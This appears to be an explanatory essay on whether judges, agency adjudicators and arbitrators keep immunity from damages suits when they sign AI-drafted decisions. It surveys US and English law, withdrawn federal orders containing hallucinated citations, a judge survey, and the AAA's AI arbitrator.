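# Accountability when judges, arbitrators and officials who cannot be sued sign machine-drafted decisions

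## Who cannot be sued for a decision they sign, and why?

A judge who decides a case wrongly generally does not owe damages to the party who lost. Arbitrators, whom the parties to a dispute pay to settle it in private, have much the same protection, and so do some officials who rule on claims inside government agencies. English judges had this protection by 1608, and it developed around people who wrote their own decisions or had a clerk to help them. Many of the people it covers now sign text that an AI system drafted. If that text contains a serious error, the party it harms may be unable to hold anyone accountable.

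Lawyers, by contrast, can be fined for what they file in court. In March 2026 the Sixth Circuit, a US federal appeals court, fined two Tennessee lawyers, Van Irion and Russ Egli, $15,000 each. The judges found more than two dozen fake citations and misstatements of fact in briefs the two had filed in three appeals over a city fireworks show. Judge John Bush (2026), in *Whiting v. City of Athens*, wrote that no court paper should contain a citation, from an AI system or any other source, that the lawyer has not personally read and verified. The lawyers did not answer when the court asked whether they had used generative AI, so the origin of the fake citations remains unknown, but this did not affect the result.

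If a judge signs an order with the same fault, the losing party can appeal, and may well win, but cannot sue the judge, however careless the judge was. *Absolute Judicial Immunity Applies Even IF a Judge’s Decision Was “Wholly” Made* (Berman, 2026) reports that a federal court in Nevada dismissed a suit against a judge accused of relying wholly on AI.

The comparison is not exact because a fine is a punishment, and the money goes to the court rather than to the victim. Irion and Egli must also pay the city's legal fees for the appeals and twice its costs. The fines required a finding of bad faith, but as Bush noted, a lawyer can owe the fees and costs even for an appeal that is inadvertently frivolous. A judge's immunity covers both carelessness and bad faith.

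A *sign-off* is the act by which a human adopts a draft and makes it a binding decision. A *protected reviewer* is a person whose signature gives the decision legal force and who cannot be sued over it, or is liable only in narrow cases, which vary by office.

### How far the protection reaches

Judges have *absolute immunity*, a complete bar to damages suits over protected acts, even if the act was careless or malicious. The leading American authority is the U.S. Supreme Court's 1872 decision in *Bradley v. Fisher*. Bradley had helped defend a man tried for the murder of Abraham Lincoln. After the jury failed to agree, the trial judge, Fisher, struck Bradley from the court's roll of attorneys for allegedly threatening to beat him. Bradley sued, and his lawyers argued that the judge had made the story up. The Court held that a judge of a court with general jurisdiction owes no damages for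 a judicial act, even if the act goes beyond the court's powers and the plaintiff alleges malice or corruption.

Under the Court's rule, judges lose immunity when they act in the clear absence of all jurisdiction over the subject, but keep it when they only exceed their jurisdiction. For example, a judge whose court deals only with wills can be liable for knowingly trying someone for theft, while a criminal court judge who passes a heavier sentence than the statute allows remains immune. Immunity also covers only judicial acts, so it excludes matters such as managing court staff.

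Most officials have only *qualified immunity*, the US rule that shields officials from damages unless they violated a clearly established right. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Butz v. Economou* (1978) made this the general rule for federal executive officials in suits over unconstitutional acts, and required any official seeking broader immunity to show why public policy demands it. Under this rule, officials owe nothing for an honest mistake of fact or law, but may owe substantial damages for an act they knew, or should have known, would break a clearly established constitutional rule.

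The same decision gave absolute immunity to officials who act as judges inside an agency. The plaintiff had sued, among others, the hearing examiner and the judicial officer in a case that the Department of Agriculture had brought against him. The U.S. Supreme Court reasoned that immunity depends on the official's function, not the branch of government. A federal hearing examiner issues subpoenas, rules on evidence and makes or recommends decisions. Federal law also provides safeguards: both sides present evidence, the hearing record is the only basis for the decision, the parties receive findings on every issue, and the agency can remove the examiner only for good cause. The Court gave absolute immunity to "persons subject to these restraints". An official who grants or refuses permits with no hearing and no opposing party would have difficulty claiming absolute immunity on that reasoning.

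*Arbitral immunity* is the protection of arbitrators from suit over their decisions. ICCA's *Survey Responses on Arbitrator Immunity* (2026), a country-by-country questionnaire from the International Council for Commercial Arbitration, reports that the US Federal Arbitration Act does not mention immunity, but almost every federal appeals court recognises it. Twenty-two states and the District of Columbia have also adopted the Revised Uniform Arbitration Act, which grants immunity expressly. Section 14 of that Act, which appears with its official comment in the National Academy of Arbitrators' *Immunity of the Arbitrator*, gives arbitrators and the organisations that administer arbitrations the same immunity from civil liability as a judge of the state's courts. Anyone who sues an arbitrator and loses on this ground must pay the arbitrator's reasonable legal fees.

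ICCA lists some limits that American courts have found on arbitrators' immunity. Immunity covers decisions, so it does not stop a claim over false advertising by an arbitration company. Some courts have suggested that it also does not protect an arbitrator who plainly lacks jurisdiction, or one who never issues an award and so no longer resembles a judge. This has the slightly odd result that an arbitrator may have to pay damages for failing to issue an award, but not for issuing a bad one on time. Parties often give up what remains of their right to sue, because the rules of the main arbitration institutions exclude liability by contract. In 2022 a federal court in New York applied such a clause to claims that immunity did not cover.

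English law gives arbitrators slightly less protection. Under section 29 of the Arbitration Act 1996, as currently worded in Lexmea's *English Arbitration Act 1996* (1996), an arbitrator is not liable for anything done or omitted in that role "unless the act or omission is shown to have been in bad faith". Carelessness alone does not meet that test. Parliament widened the protection with effect from August 2025. According to the explanatory notes to the *Arbitration Act 2025* (2025), an arbitrator can now be made to pay the costs of a court application for removal only in cases of bad faith, and is liable for resigning only if a complainant shows that the resignation was unreasonable. Parties can still revoke an arbitrator's authority or ask a court to remove the arbitrator, who may then lose the fee.

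| Who signs | Protection from damages suits | Usual exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| Judge (US) | Absolute immunity | Clear absence of all jurisdiction; acts that are not judicial |
| Adjudicator in a federal agency (US) | Absolute immunity, where the safeguards of a formal hearing apply | Acts that are not judicial |
| Other federal executive official (US) | Qualified immunity | Violation of a clearly established right |
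| Arbitrator (US, revised Act) | Same immunity as a judge | Acts other than deciding; clear absence of jurisdiction; failure to issue an award |
| Arbitrator (England) | Immunity under section 29 | Bad faith; unreasonable resignation |

### The reasons for it

The first reason the case law gives for judicial immunity is independence. The U.S. Supreme Court held in *Bradley* that a judge must be "free to act upon his own convictions" without fear of personal consequences. The Court observed that the lawsuits that stir the deepest feelings are often those with conflicting evidence and doubtful law, and that the loser will believe almost anything about the judge before accepting that the decision was sound. A person angry enough to sue will also allege whatever the law requires. Immunity with an exception for malice would therefore protect no judge, since every plaintiff would plead malice.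 Immunity extends even to corrupt judges because the courts saw no way to expose them to suit without exposing honest judges as well.

*Bradley* also gives a practical reason for immunity. A judge who might have to defend each decision would need to keep a complete record of the evidence, authorities and arguments in every contested case. So would the judge who heard the suit against the first, because the loser of that suit might sue again. Immunity protects finality as much as convenience, since a disappointed party should not be able to reopen the dispute by suing the person who decided it. The explanatory notes to the *Arbitration Act 2025* give the same reason for protecting arbitrators.

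The US Supreme Court applied these principles in *Pierson v. Ray* in 1967. Black and white Episcopal clergymen had tried to use a segregated waiting room at a bus terminal in Jackson, Mississippi. The police arrested them, and a local judge sentenced each of those who later sued to the maximum of four months in jail and a $200 fine. One won on appeal, and the cases against the others were then dropped. They sued the judge and the police under a federal civil rights statute of 1871. Chief Justice Earl Warren held that the judge was immune and that the police officers had only a defence of good faith and probable cause. He wrote that a judge's errors "may be corrected on appeal", but that a judge should not have to fear that unsatisfied litigants will hound him with lawsuits.

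Justice William Douglas dissented, noting that the statute made "every person" liable and that the Congress of 1871 knew some judges had taken part in the abuses it wanted to stop. He gave the example of a judge who conspires with the police to convict a dissenter. He thought the inhibiting effect of such suits was speculative and the harm of leaving deliberate wrongs without redress was far greater. Because Douglas had knowing and intentional wrongs in mind, a judge who signs a faulty draft out of inattention would probably have escaped liability on his view too.

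The legal scholar Richard Epstein, in *Private-Law Models for Official Immunity* (1978), used ordinary accident law to analyse official immunity. He saw no reason to give a government doctor special immunity, because the doctor does the same work as a private one and the rules on medical negligence already allow for its difficulty. But he concluded that ordinary liability rules fit badly where the law requires an official to use discretion in choosing between rival claims, because the official cannot decline to choose and one side's success is often the other's defeat. The argument is persuasive for questions of judgment but much weaker for the question of whether a cited case exists, which involves no discretion. Absolute immunity covers both kinds of question because it attaches to the decision as a whole.

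### Immunity and the other checks

The remaining justification is that suits against judges are less necessary than suits against other people, because the legal process has other ways to prevent and correct error. Warren relied on appeal. In *Butz*, the U.S. Supreme Court gave a longer list: judges are insulated from political influence, precedent constrains them, opposing parties contest each other's claims, and a higher court can correct mistakes. It held that these safeguards "tend to reduce the need for private damages actions".

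Unlike the other arguments for immunity, this one claims only that safeguards reduce the need for suits. It also assumes that courts and hearings work well enough to catch errors. The Court relied on that assumption in *Butz*, where it found that "in light of these safeguards" the value of independent judgment clearly outweighed the risk of an unconstitutional act. But it was discussing malicious and unconstitutional conduct, not the possibility that a judge might sign a text without reading it closely. If the safeguards catch fewer errors than the Court assumed, immunity does more harm than it thought. Immunity could still be defended, but only on the grounds that judges need independence and that losing parties want to sue.

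The premise may not hold for machine-drafted decisions. Precedent constrains a judge only if the precedents are real, and AI systems sometimes produce *hallucinated authority*, a case, statute or article that does not exist. An appeal helps only a party who notices the error and can afford to pursue it. The contest between opposing parties worked well in *Whiting*, where the city raised doubts about the other side's citations in a footnote to its brief and the judges ended up checking every one. But that contest mostly takes place before anyone drafts the decision, and an opponent does not usually get to examine a judge's draft before it is signed.

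Immunity is harder to justify for arbitrators. The official comment to section 14, as the National Academy of Arbitrators reproduces it, bases their immunity on their resemblance to judges and cites *Butz*. But the losing party in an arbitration has no ordinary appeal. A court may annul the award (called *setting aside*, or vacatur in the United States), and the federal grounds that ICCA lists are corruption, evident partiality, misconduct and excess of powers, which do not include an ordinary mistake of law. American arbitrators therefore have a judge's immunity without the appeals that Warren gave as a reason for it.

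### The accountability gap

An *accountability gap* exists when a wrong decision causes loss and nobody who could have prevented it faces any consequence. A footnote by Bush in *Whiting* shows how a signature normally prevents this. The court suspected that someone else had written the lawyers' briefs, and Bush observed that the main concern with ghostwriting is that the true author escapes liability. The two lawyers who signed the briefs still had to pay. A court cannot fine an AI system that writes a decision, and if the signer is also immune, the signature gives the decision its force without making anyone liable for it.

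Immunity can leave the victim without compensation. The clergymen in *Pierson* had their convictions set aside, but they got no money from the appeal for the arrest or the trial, and they could recover nothing from the judge. The government does not necessarily pay in the official's place. In *Butz*, the U.S. Supreme Court noted that the federal statute on claims against the government excludes injuries from discretionary acts, even when the official abused that discretion.

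Immunity may also leave carelessness undeterred. In the same passage, where it refused to give every official absolute immunity, the Court recognised that a suit that always fails neither compensates the citizen nor discourages the next violation. How much less care a protected reviewer takes in practice is a question of economics and evidence. Compensating victims would not necessarily deter carelessness, since a public fund could pay them without giving any judge a reason to read more closely.

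Finally, the injured party may never learn what happened. A damages suit forces the defendant to produce documents and testify, but immunity ends the suit before that stage. Section 14 of the revised Act also protects arbitrators from having to testify or produce records about a ruling, to the same extent as judges. The National Academy of Arbitrators text makes an exception for a party seeking to annul an award for corruption, fraud, partiality or misconduct, but the party must first make out a plausible case from other evidence. Someone who only suspects that an arbitrator signed an unread draft will rarely have that evidence.

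Irion and Egli, two lawyers, suggested that the clerk of the Sixth Circuit, who signs its orders, was deciding their motions without the judges' knowledge. Bush replied that the judges had personally reviewed each motion and had drafted the disputed order themselves. There is no reason to doubt him, but the judges gave that account voluntarily.

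## How are machines used to draft these decisions, and what errors have been signed?

Most of what outsiders know about AI in judges' chambers comes from judges' voluntary accounts or from errors that someone happened to catch. These accounts and errors involve several uses of AI, and some uses are much riskier than others.

A judge or clerk may use an AI system to find cases or summarise the papers in a file. The main danger is that the system invents a case or a fact. A reader can catch this by looking up every source.

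A judge may also decide the case first and then have the system write out the reasons. American judges have long worked this way with human clerks. In the ABA Journal's *Who—or what—is to blame for 2 federal judges' error-filled withdrawn opinions?*, Shira Scheindlin, a former federal judge in New York, says that in her experience most judges discuss each issue with the clerk, so that the clerk knows how the judge wants to rule, and then edit the clerk's draft. A judge who does this with a machine can compare the draft with a conclusion already reached, but the draft may still contain invented support for it.

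A machine draft is riskier when it is written before the judge has decided, because it then proposes the outcome as well as the reasons. The judge may first learn about the case from the machine's account of it. A database search will reveal a fake citation, but not a poor judgment about which witness to believe.

### What federal judges report

For *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts*, Jaitley, Linna and colleagues (2026) sent a five-minute questionnaire in December 2025 to a random sample of 502 of the 1,738 US federal bankruptcy, magistrate, district and appeals court judges. Of the 112 who replied, 61.6% used at least one AI tool in their judicial work, but only 22.4% used one weekly or daily. The most widely used tool was the AI research feature of Westlaw, a legal database, which 38.4% had used, followed by ChatGPT at 28.6%.

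Research was by far the most common task. Only two of the 110 judges who answered the question about tasks said they used AI to draft orders, opinions or other documents filed in cases.

| Task | Judges who report using AI for it |
|---|---|
| Legal research | 30.0% |
| Reviewing documents | 15.5% |
| Drafting documents not filed in cases, such as letters | 7.3% |
| Informing decisions | 4.5% |
| Editing documents filed in cases | 2.7% |
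| Drafting documents filed in cases | 1.8% |
| Making decisions | 1.8% |

Judges reported somewhat more use by their staff, and 39.8% said that others in chambers used AI for legal research. A third of the judges permit or encourage staff to use AI, 20.4% formally prohibit it, 17.6% discourage it, and 24.1% have no official policy. These categories overlap in practice. One judge who encourages AI has a firm rule against letting it write orders or opinions, while another who formally prohibits it lets clerks use it for research on Westlaw. Many of the judges who commented distinguished between using AI for research and using it for writing, whichever policy they had reported.

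Some comments also described errors that people in chambers had caught. A law clerk who had just finished a memo asked an AI system to write one on the same question, and 10 of the 11 cases it cited were fake. Another judge had heard of a colleague who used AI to summarise a transcript, and the summary included a witness who had never testified.

The survey's response rate of 22.3% limits what it can prove. Jaitley and colleagues give a margin of error of plus or minus 9 percentage points for a question that splits the judges evenly, but this covers only random sampling error, not differences between the judges who replied and the 390 who did not. The share of AI users in the whole sample would be about 14% if none of those 390 used AI and about 91% if all of them did. Neither extreme is likely, but the true figure could lie well outside the 9-point margin.

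The figure for drafting is even less reliable. Two judges in 110 would correspond to about 30 of the 1,738, but the sample is so small that the real number could be anywhere from a handful to a hundred. Judges also had a reason to hold back, because the questionnaire arrived two months after a senator had publicly questioned two of their colleagues about AI errors. They may not know how their clerks use AI. Fifteen judges who said they did not use AI in their work had reported, a few questions earlier, that they used at least one of the listed tools. The survey is good evidence that many federal judges have tried AI, mainly for research, but it does not reliably show that few of them sign machine-drafted text. It also does not cover state judges, who are the majority of American judges.

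### The AI arbitrator

In one arbitration service, a machine drafts the decision before the human arbitrator has decided. The American Arbitration Association (AAA), a large non-profit that administers arbitrations, and its international division, the ICDR, opened the service in November 2025 and call it the AI arbitrator. For now, they offer it only for construction disputes between two parties with no live witnesses, as the AAA announced in *AAA-ICDR AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases* (2025). The association trained the system on its own past construction awards and refined it with expert-labelled examples. It plans to extend the service to other industries and larger claims.

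The American Arbitration Association's *Your Questions Answered About the AAA AI Arbitrator* describes how the service produces an award. Both parties must agree to use it, and if either refuses, the case goes to traditional arbitration. The parties submit their claims and evidence, the system summarises them, and each side confirms that the summary of its submissions is correct. The system then analyses the evidence, applies the law and drafts a proposed award with citations to the record. A specially trained human arbitrator reviews the draft, revises it where necessary and issues it as a binding award.

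The parties never see the draft, so they can check only how the system interpreted their submissions, not how it weighed the evidence or which rules of law it applied. They can spot a mistake in the reasoning only once it appears in the final award, when the grounds for setting aside are narrow. They also cannot compare the draft with the award to see whether the arbitrator changed anything.

The association says accountability "stays human" because the arbitrator is responsible for finding and correcting any errors before the award goes out. Accountability here means a duty, and an American arbitrator who neglects it is still immune from a damages suit over the award.

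The association's page of October 2025 cites "early testing" in which disputes ended 20–25% sooner and cost at least 35% less. Bloomberg Government's *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution* (2026) reports a later claim by the association that the system can cut the length of a case from 60–75 days to 30–45. That 40–50% reduction is about twice the earlier figure, and neither source explains the difference. Neither gives the number of cases behind the claims, or how often the human arbitrator changes the draft. Without that rate, an outsider cannot judge what the human review adds. Even a low rate would be ambiguous, since an arbitrator may leave a draft alone because it is right or because they did not check it carefully.

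The AAA service is openly described as using AI, but because arbitration is confidential, nobody knows how many arbitrators use AI on their own initiative. In *LaPaglia v. Valve*, a party accused an AAA arbitrator of using ChatGPT to decide a dispute in 2024. A federal court in California dismissed the case in December 2025 for lack of jurisdiction, without resolving the accusation. *ARIHQ v. Santé Québec*, a Quebec court case, raises a similar question about how much an arbitrator may delegate to a machine.

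### Two orders withdrawn in 2025

The best-documented errors by American judges date from the summer of 2025. On June 30, Judge Julien Neals of the federal court in New Jersey refused to dismiss a securities fraud suit over the drug company CorMedix. Three weeks later the defendants' lawyers sent the court a list of errors. Grassley (2025) recounts in a letter to the judge that the opinion contained quotations that the defendants said they had never made, and others that did not appear in the decisions it cited. It also stated that courts had denied motions to dismiss when they had granted them.

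Neals withdrew the opinion the next day. By then, according to Above the Law's *Federal Judge Pulls Opinion With Fake Quotes* (2025), shareholders suing another company, Outlook Therapeutics, had already cited it as persuasive precedent.

On July 20, Judge Henry Wingate of the federal court in southern Mississippi temporarily blocked a state law that restricts diversity, equity and inclusion programmes in public schools and colleges. *Federal appeals court takes state DEI case away from Judge Henry Wingate* (Arrington, 2026) lists the order's errors. The order named 11 plaintiffs who had never been parties to the case and two defendants whom nobody had sued. It quoted the statute as banning "critical race theory" and "institutional bias", phrases that are not in it. It relied on sworn declarations from four people who did not appear in the record.

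The state's lawyers pointed out the errors two days later. The court removed the order from the public docket and replaced it with a corrected version, also dated July 20. The state then asked the court to restore the original and explain what had happened. Wingate declined, calling the errors "clerical", and ruled that the court had no obligation to explain them (Smith, 2025, *Mississippi Judge Won't Explain TRO Errors In Suit Over DEI*).

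### What the judges told the Senate inquiry

Both explanations became public only because Chuck Grassley, chairman of the Senate Judiciary Committee, wrote to the two judges on October 6, 2025, to ask whether they or their staff had used generative AI. They replied two weeks later through Robert Conrad, director of the office that administers the federal courts.

Neals (2025) wrote that a law school intern had used ChatGPT for legal research, without permission and without telling anyone. Chambers policy already banned generative AI for research and drafting, but staff had heard it only by word of mouth. Wingate (2025) wrote that a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, as a "foundational drafting assistant" to pull together public information from the docket. Only Wingate admitted that his staff had used AI to draft an order, although the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley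 Releases Judges’ Responses Owning Up to AI Use* states that both judges admitted this.

Both judges blamed the docketing of an early draft that had skipped review. Their chambers normally put every draft through several levels of review, including a cite-checking tool. The judges gave this explanation in almost the same words, in letters dated a day apart. Neither explained how an early draft came to be issued in the judge's name, or said whether the judge had read it first.

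If the accounts are right, the sign-off failed in a way that could have happened without AI. AI changed what the unreviewed draft contained. Scheindlin knew of no judge or clerk who had invented a quotation or the name of a case, according to the ABA Journal. An unchecked draft by a human clerk might be badly argued or out of date, but it would be unlikely to contain witnesses who did not exist. Skipping the review was therefore less risky when people wrote the first drafts.

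The judges adopted different remedies. Neals put the ban on AI into writing and added to the existing review procedure. Wingate did not mention a ban, but now requires a second law clerk to review every draft independently, and staff to print each cited case from Westlaw and attach it to the final version. Wingate's rule seems the better safeguard against fake cases, because staff cannot print a nonexistent case from Westlaw. Neals's intern had already broken one ban, and putting it in writing does not help anyone detect the next breach. Printing the cases would not expose an invented declaration, so catching one still depends on the second clerk.

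Both remedies add work for clerks. Neither judge described a new check that judges must do themselves, although the Sixth Circuit demanded such personal checking from lawyers in *Whiting*. The Volokh Conspiracy law blog's post *Two Federal Judges Apologize For Issuing Opinions With AI Hallucinations* predicts that some judges will add layers of review and that others, who delegate much of their work to clerks, will not. It advises litigants to check any decision against them for hallucinations, because this costs less than an appeal.

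That advice assumes the litigant can do the checking. Grassley observed in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Calls on the Federal Judiciary to Formally Regulate AI Use* that both errors arose in cases between sophisticated parties with the resources to push back. He feared that the truth might never have emerged if the litigant had been poor or had no lawyer. The concern is reasonable, and it means the known incidents are a minimum, because they are the ones in which a capable opponent read the order closely and was willing to tell a judge about the mistakes.

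The Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts (2025), which Conrad heads, told Grassley that it does not systematically track incidents in which judges act on suspected AI use in court filings, and it gave no count of errors in judges' own orders. It had issued interim guidance to all federal courts on July 31, 2025, after both faulty orders. The guidance cautions against delegating core judicial functions, such as deciding cases, to AI and recommends that users independently verify all AI output. It recommends only that users consider whether and to whom to disclose their use of AI.

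### The Fifth Circuit's response

The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Mississippi and Texas, has since commented twice on judges' use of AI. The first comment came in February 2026, in the appeal *La Union del Pueblo Entero v. Abbott*. The district judge had told the *Wall Street Journal* that he used AI as an aid in a case on Texas election law. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Fifth Circuit Comments on District Judge's Discussion of Using AI* quotes Judge Edith Jones, who wrote that it was "uncertain" whether that was the case under appeal. Jones added that the public must not get the impression that federal judges "outsource our judgment to AI tools", but the court identified no error that AI had caused.

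On October 22, 2026, the Fifth Circuit threw out the preliminary injunction that Wingate had later granted against the Mississippi law and ordered that a different judge take over the case. Judge Jerry Smith's opinion called the orders "sloppy edicts based on falsehoods and fabrications". *5th Circuit reassigns Mississippi DEI case after judge's orders cite fabricated parties* (Robinson, 2026) notes that the court also found misreadings of Supreme Court precedent, so the fabrications were not the only reason for the result. One of the three judges, Catharina Haynes, joined only the final paragraph, which disposed of the appeal. The opinion did not sanction Wingate, and judges are disciplined through a separate procedure.

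The court also found that even the corrected order cited a decision that does not exist, *Cousins v. School Board of City of Norfolk*. Wingate's letter to the Senate had not mentioned this, although the news site *Mississippi Today* had questioned the citation in July 2025, three months before he wrote it. The skipped review is a less satisfying explanation for this error, because the chambers had already received a list of errors in the first order and had every reason to check the corrected one line by line. Wingate had also assured the Senate that the mistakes did not affect the "core legal reasoning", which is hard to accept when the corrected order still relied on an invented precedent.

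Wingate had removed the original order from public view, so the court could compare the two versions only because the state's lawyers had attached the original to a later motion. Smith called the panel "lucky" that they had. Neals had also taken his faulty opinion off the public docket. Wingate and Neals both said they did not want anyone to rely on a flawed text, but a court can achieve that sensible aim by marking an order as withdrawn and leaving it public.

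The teachers, students and parents who brought the case had no part in the errors, but they lost the injunction they had won. Mississippi can enforce the law again while they argue their case before a new judge.

### Errors that arrive in the parties' papers

A judge can sign machine-made errors even if no one in chambers uses AI, because courts often borrow from lawyers' filings. In May 2025 Michael Wilner, a retired magistrate judge acting as a special master (someone a court appoints to handle part of a case), fined a plaintiff's law firms $31,100 for fake citations. Ars Technica's *Judge admits nearly being persuaded by AI hallucinations in court filing* (2025) reports that Wilner at first believed the citations were real and "almost" put them into an order.

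The risk is greater when a lawyer drafts the order itself. American trial judges often ask the winning side for a proposed order, which the judge may edit or simply sign. In March 2026 the Supreme Court of Georgia heard an appeal from a murder conviction after the trial judge had refused a new trial. Chief Justice Nels Peterson told the prosecutor that the judge's order cited at least five cases that did not exist. At least five more citations did not support the points they were cited for. The prosecutor replied that someone had revised the order after she submitted it, but Peterson pointed out that the same nonexistent cases were in her earlier brief. *Georgia Court Order Apparently Included AI-Hallucinated Cases, Copied from Prosecutor's Proposed Order* (Volokh, 2026) recounts the exchange. An earlier trial court order in another Georgia case, *Shahid v. Esaam*, also cited fake cases.

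Only checking the citations, not a rule about AI in chambers, would have prevented these errors, and some judges doubt that they can do that checking. One respondent to the survey by Jaitley and colleagues, who has had between 3,500 and 5,500 cases open at a time, admitted they would probably not notice fake cases in a brief unless the opposing lawyer pointed them out. If prosecutors cite fake cases in a murder appeal, that lawyer represents the defendant, who may be in prison while the court discovers the error.

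## Do judges and arbitrators keep their immunity when a machine wrote the decision?

Under current American law, a judge who signs a machine's ruling without reading it is almost certainly still immune from a damages suit. A federal court in Nevada reached that result in August 2026, in what appears to be the first decision on the question. American arbitrators are probably immune too. An arbitrator who signs an unread award runs a greater risk of liability in England and Quebec, where the law makes exceptions to immunity for serious misconduct.

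### Phillips v. Parlade

T. Matthew Phillips had a divorce case before Judge Mari Parlade in a Nevada family court. Yona's *No Can Sue* recounts that Parlade denied five of his motions in a single document. She called them frivolous because they lacked the heading "MEMORANDUM OF POINTS AND AUTHORITIES", which the local rules require. Phillips said his motions had the heading, but not in capital letters. He concluded that an AI system had reviewed the motions and missed the heading, and that Parlade had not checked the result. He sued her in federal court for violating his constitutional right to a fair tribunal.

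His evidence was weak. A hurried clerk could have made the same mistake, and a modern language model would usually recognise the phrase with or without capitals. Berman notes that no fact in the federal decision suggests that Parlade used AI, and no court has found that she did.

Phillips argued that a ruling issued "without any discretionary human thought" is not a judicial act, and that a judge who delegates the entire decision acts in the clear absence of all jurisdiction. Reason's *Judge's Allegedly "Relying Wholly" on AI in Order Is Covered by Judicial* (2026) quotes both arguments from the decision. Either argument would have defeated immunity if the court had accepted it.

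Judge Gloria Navarro rejected both on August 12, 2026. To decide whether an act is judicial, she considered four factors:

- whether the act is a normal judicial function;
- whether the events occurred in the judge's chambers;
- whether the controversy centred on a case pending before the judge;
- whether the events arose from a confrontation with the judge in an official capacity.

Navarro found that issuing a ruling is "clearly a normal judicial function" and that the dispute centred on Phillips's own case. Phillips had not alleged that anything happened outside chambers. Navarro did not discuss the fourth factor separately, but it could hardly have helped him, since he was complaining about a ruling Parlade made as the judge in his case. Her only comment on jurisdiction was that he had cited no authority for his view. She dismissed the suit with prejudice, so he cannot bring it again.

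None of the four factors concerns how the judge reached the decision, so Navarro could dismiss the suit without finding out whether Parlade had used AI. Tom's Hardware's *Judge allegedly outsourced entire ruling to AI and still can't be sued* points out that she also did not decide whether judges may use AI in this way. *Reason* adds that litigants can still raise the objection in a state appeal or in disciplinary proceedings.

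The decision is a weak precedent because it does not bind other courts and the case against immunity was not argued as well as it could have been. Phillips is licensed to practise law in California, but he represented himself. In the U.S. District Court for the District of Nevada's *Order to Show Cause* (2025), Magistrate Judge Nancy Koppe counted this as at least his tenth federal suit over state court matters. He had won none of them, and she proposed restricting his future filings. In *Plaintiff's Response to Order to Show Cause*, Phillips (2025) accepted the restrictions but argued that the AI suit raised issues no court had decided before, and he was probably right about that.

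No appeal has been reported, and the usual 30-day deadline passed in September 2026. An appeal might have failed anyway under the Rooker-Feldman doctrine, which prevents federal trial courts from reviewing state court judgments. According to Yona, Navarro did not rule on that doctrine.

Mealey's *OpenAI, Court Officials Escape Claims Over Attorney's AI-Disciplinary Referral* (2026) reports that a New York judge also took a broad view of immunity, holding court officials immune for referring a lawyer for discipline. The AI errors were in the lawyer's brief, so the ruling offers little guidance on machine-drafted decisions.

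### Why careless decisions are still judicial acts

Navarro's reasoning goes back to the U.S. Supreme Court's *Stump v. Sparkman* (1978). In July 1971 a mother in Indiana petitioned Judge Harold Stump for authority to have her 15-year-old daughter sterilised. The petition described the girl as "somewhat retarded". Stump approved it the same day, without holding a hearing, notifying the girl or appointing anyone to represent her. Doctors operated soon afterwards on the daughter, Linda Sparkman, who thought she was having her appendix removed. She learned the truth years later and sued.

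The U.S. Supreme Court ruled for Stump by five votes to three. It asked whether judges normally perform the function he had performed and whether the parties had dealt with him as a judge. It answered yes to both, because judges like Stump often approve petitions about the affairs of minors, such as the settlement of a child's legal claim. Pusey (2019), in *Supreme Court weighs in on judicial immunity*, quotes the majority's statement that immunity survives even "grave procedural errors". Stump remained immune after approving a sterilisation in a day without hearing from the person concerned, so a judge who fails to read a draft is unlikely to lose immunity.

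The result depended on how generally the Court described the act. Judges often approve petitions about minors, but they rarely order the sterilisation of a child without a hearing. In dissent, Justice Potter Stewart objected that a judge is not free, "like a loose cannon, to inflict indiscriminate damage" by claiming to act judicially. He added that Stump's approval had involved no real case, no opposing parties and no possibility of appeal. Justice Lewis Powell dissented separately because Stump had prevented any appeal that might have corrected the error. Phillips could not easily have relied on either dissent, since he had a real case and could appeal.

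In *Mireles v. Waco* (1991), the Court explained why it describes a judge's act in general terms. A public defender alleged that a California judge, angry that the lawyer was not in the courtroom, had ordered police officers to use excessive force to bring him there. The Court held that ordering officers to bring someone to court is a normal judicial function, even if ordering excessive force is not. If the act were described more specifically, it reasoned, any serious mistake would cease to be a judicial act, because making mistakes is not a judge's normal function. The same logic defeats Phillips's argument, because issuing rulings is a normal judicial function even though issuing them without thinking about them is not.

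Judges do not have absolute immunity for work that isn't judicial. In *Forrester v. White* (1988), a probation officer alleged that a judge had demoted and fired her because she was a woman. The U.S. Supreme Court held that the judge did not have absolute immunity from her suit, because employment decisions are administrative even when a judge makes them. The result would have been the same if the judge had considered the dismissal carefully.

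The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Sixth Circuit decided *Till v. King* (2026) nine days after *Phillips*, and the case illustrates the distinction. Judge Kenneth King of Michigan was telling teenagers in his courtroom about his career when a 15-year-old girl fell asleep. According to the complaint, court officers handcuffed her, dressed her in a jail jumpsuit and locked her in a cell for hours. King then put her through a mock trial, which he streamed on the court's YouTube channel.

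The Sixth Circuit rejected King's claim of immunity and let the suit proceed, partly because the girl's treatment involved no case number, order or court record. It reasoned that an order or record is a sign of a judicial act, and noted that Stump had signed a petition and acted on it. On the facts alleged, King can be sued even though he put a good deal of thought into his mock trial. Parlade cannot be sued over her ruling, even if she put no thought into it as alleged, because it was an order in a pending case.

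Phillips's argument about jurisdiction fails for a similar reason. A family court judge has jurisdiction over divorce cases regardless of how she reaches her rulings on motions. Nahmod Law (2025) notes that immunity applies even where jurisdiction is debatable. The Sixth Circuit observed in *Till* that the jurisdiction exception presupposes a judicial act, so Phillips's two arguments could not both be correct, although litigants may plead in the alternative.

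### The court reporter argument

A better argument against immunity for an unthinking judge starts with a case about a court reporter, who makes the official transcript of a trial. In 1986 a federal jury convicted Antoine of bank robbery. He appealed and ordered a transcript, which the court told the reporter to deliver by May 29. More than two years later she still had not delivered it, and explained that she had lost many of her notes. Antoine waited four years for his appeal, and sued her and the firm that had hired her.

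In *Antoine v. Byers & Anderson, Inc.* (1993), the lower courts held that a court reporter and her firm were absolutely immune, but the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously disagreed. As in *Butz v. Economou*, the Court required anyone who claims absolute immunity to justify it. Officials who are not judges can have a judge's immunity if they exercise the same kind of discretionary judgment, but a court reporter has no discretion, because federal law requires a word-for-word record.

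The defendants had compared the reporter to judges of earlier centuries who took their own notes at trial. The U.S. Supreme Court replied that those judges chose what to write down. It thought it "far less clear" that immunity would protect the transcription work of a judge who felt bound to record the whole proceeding verbatim.

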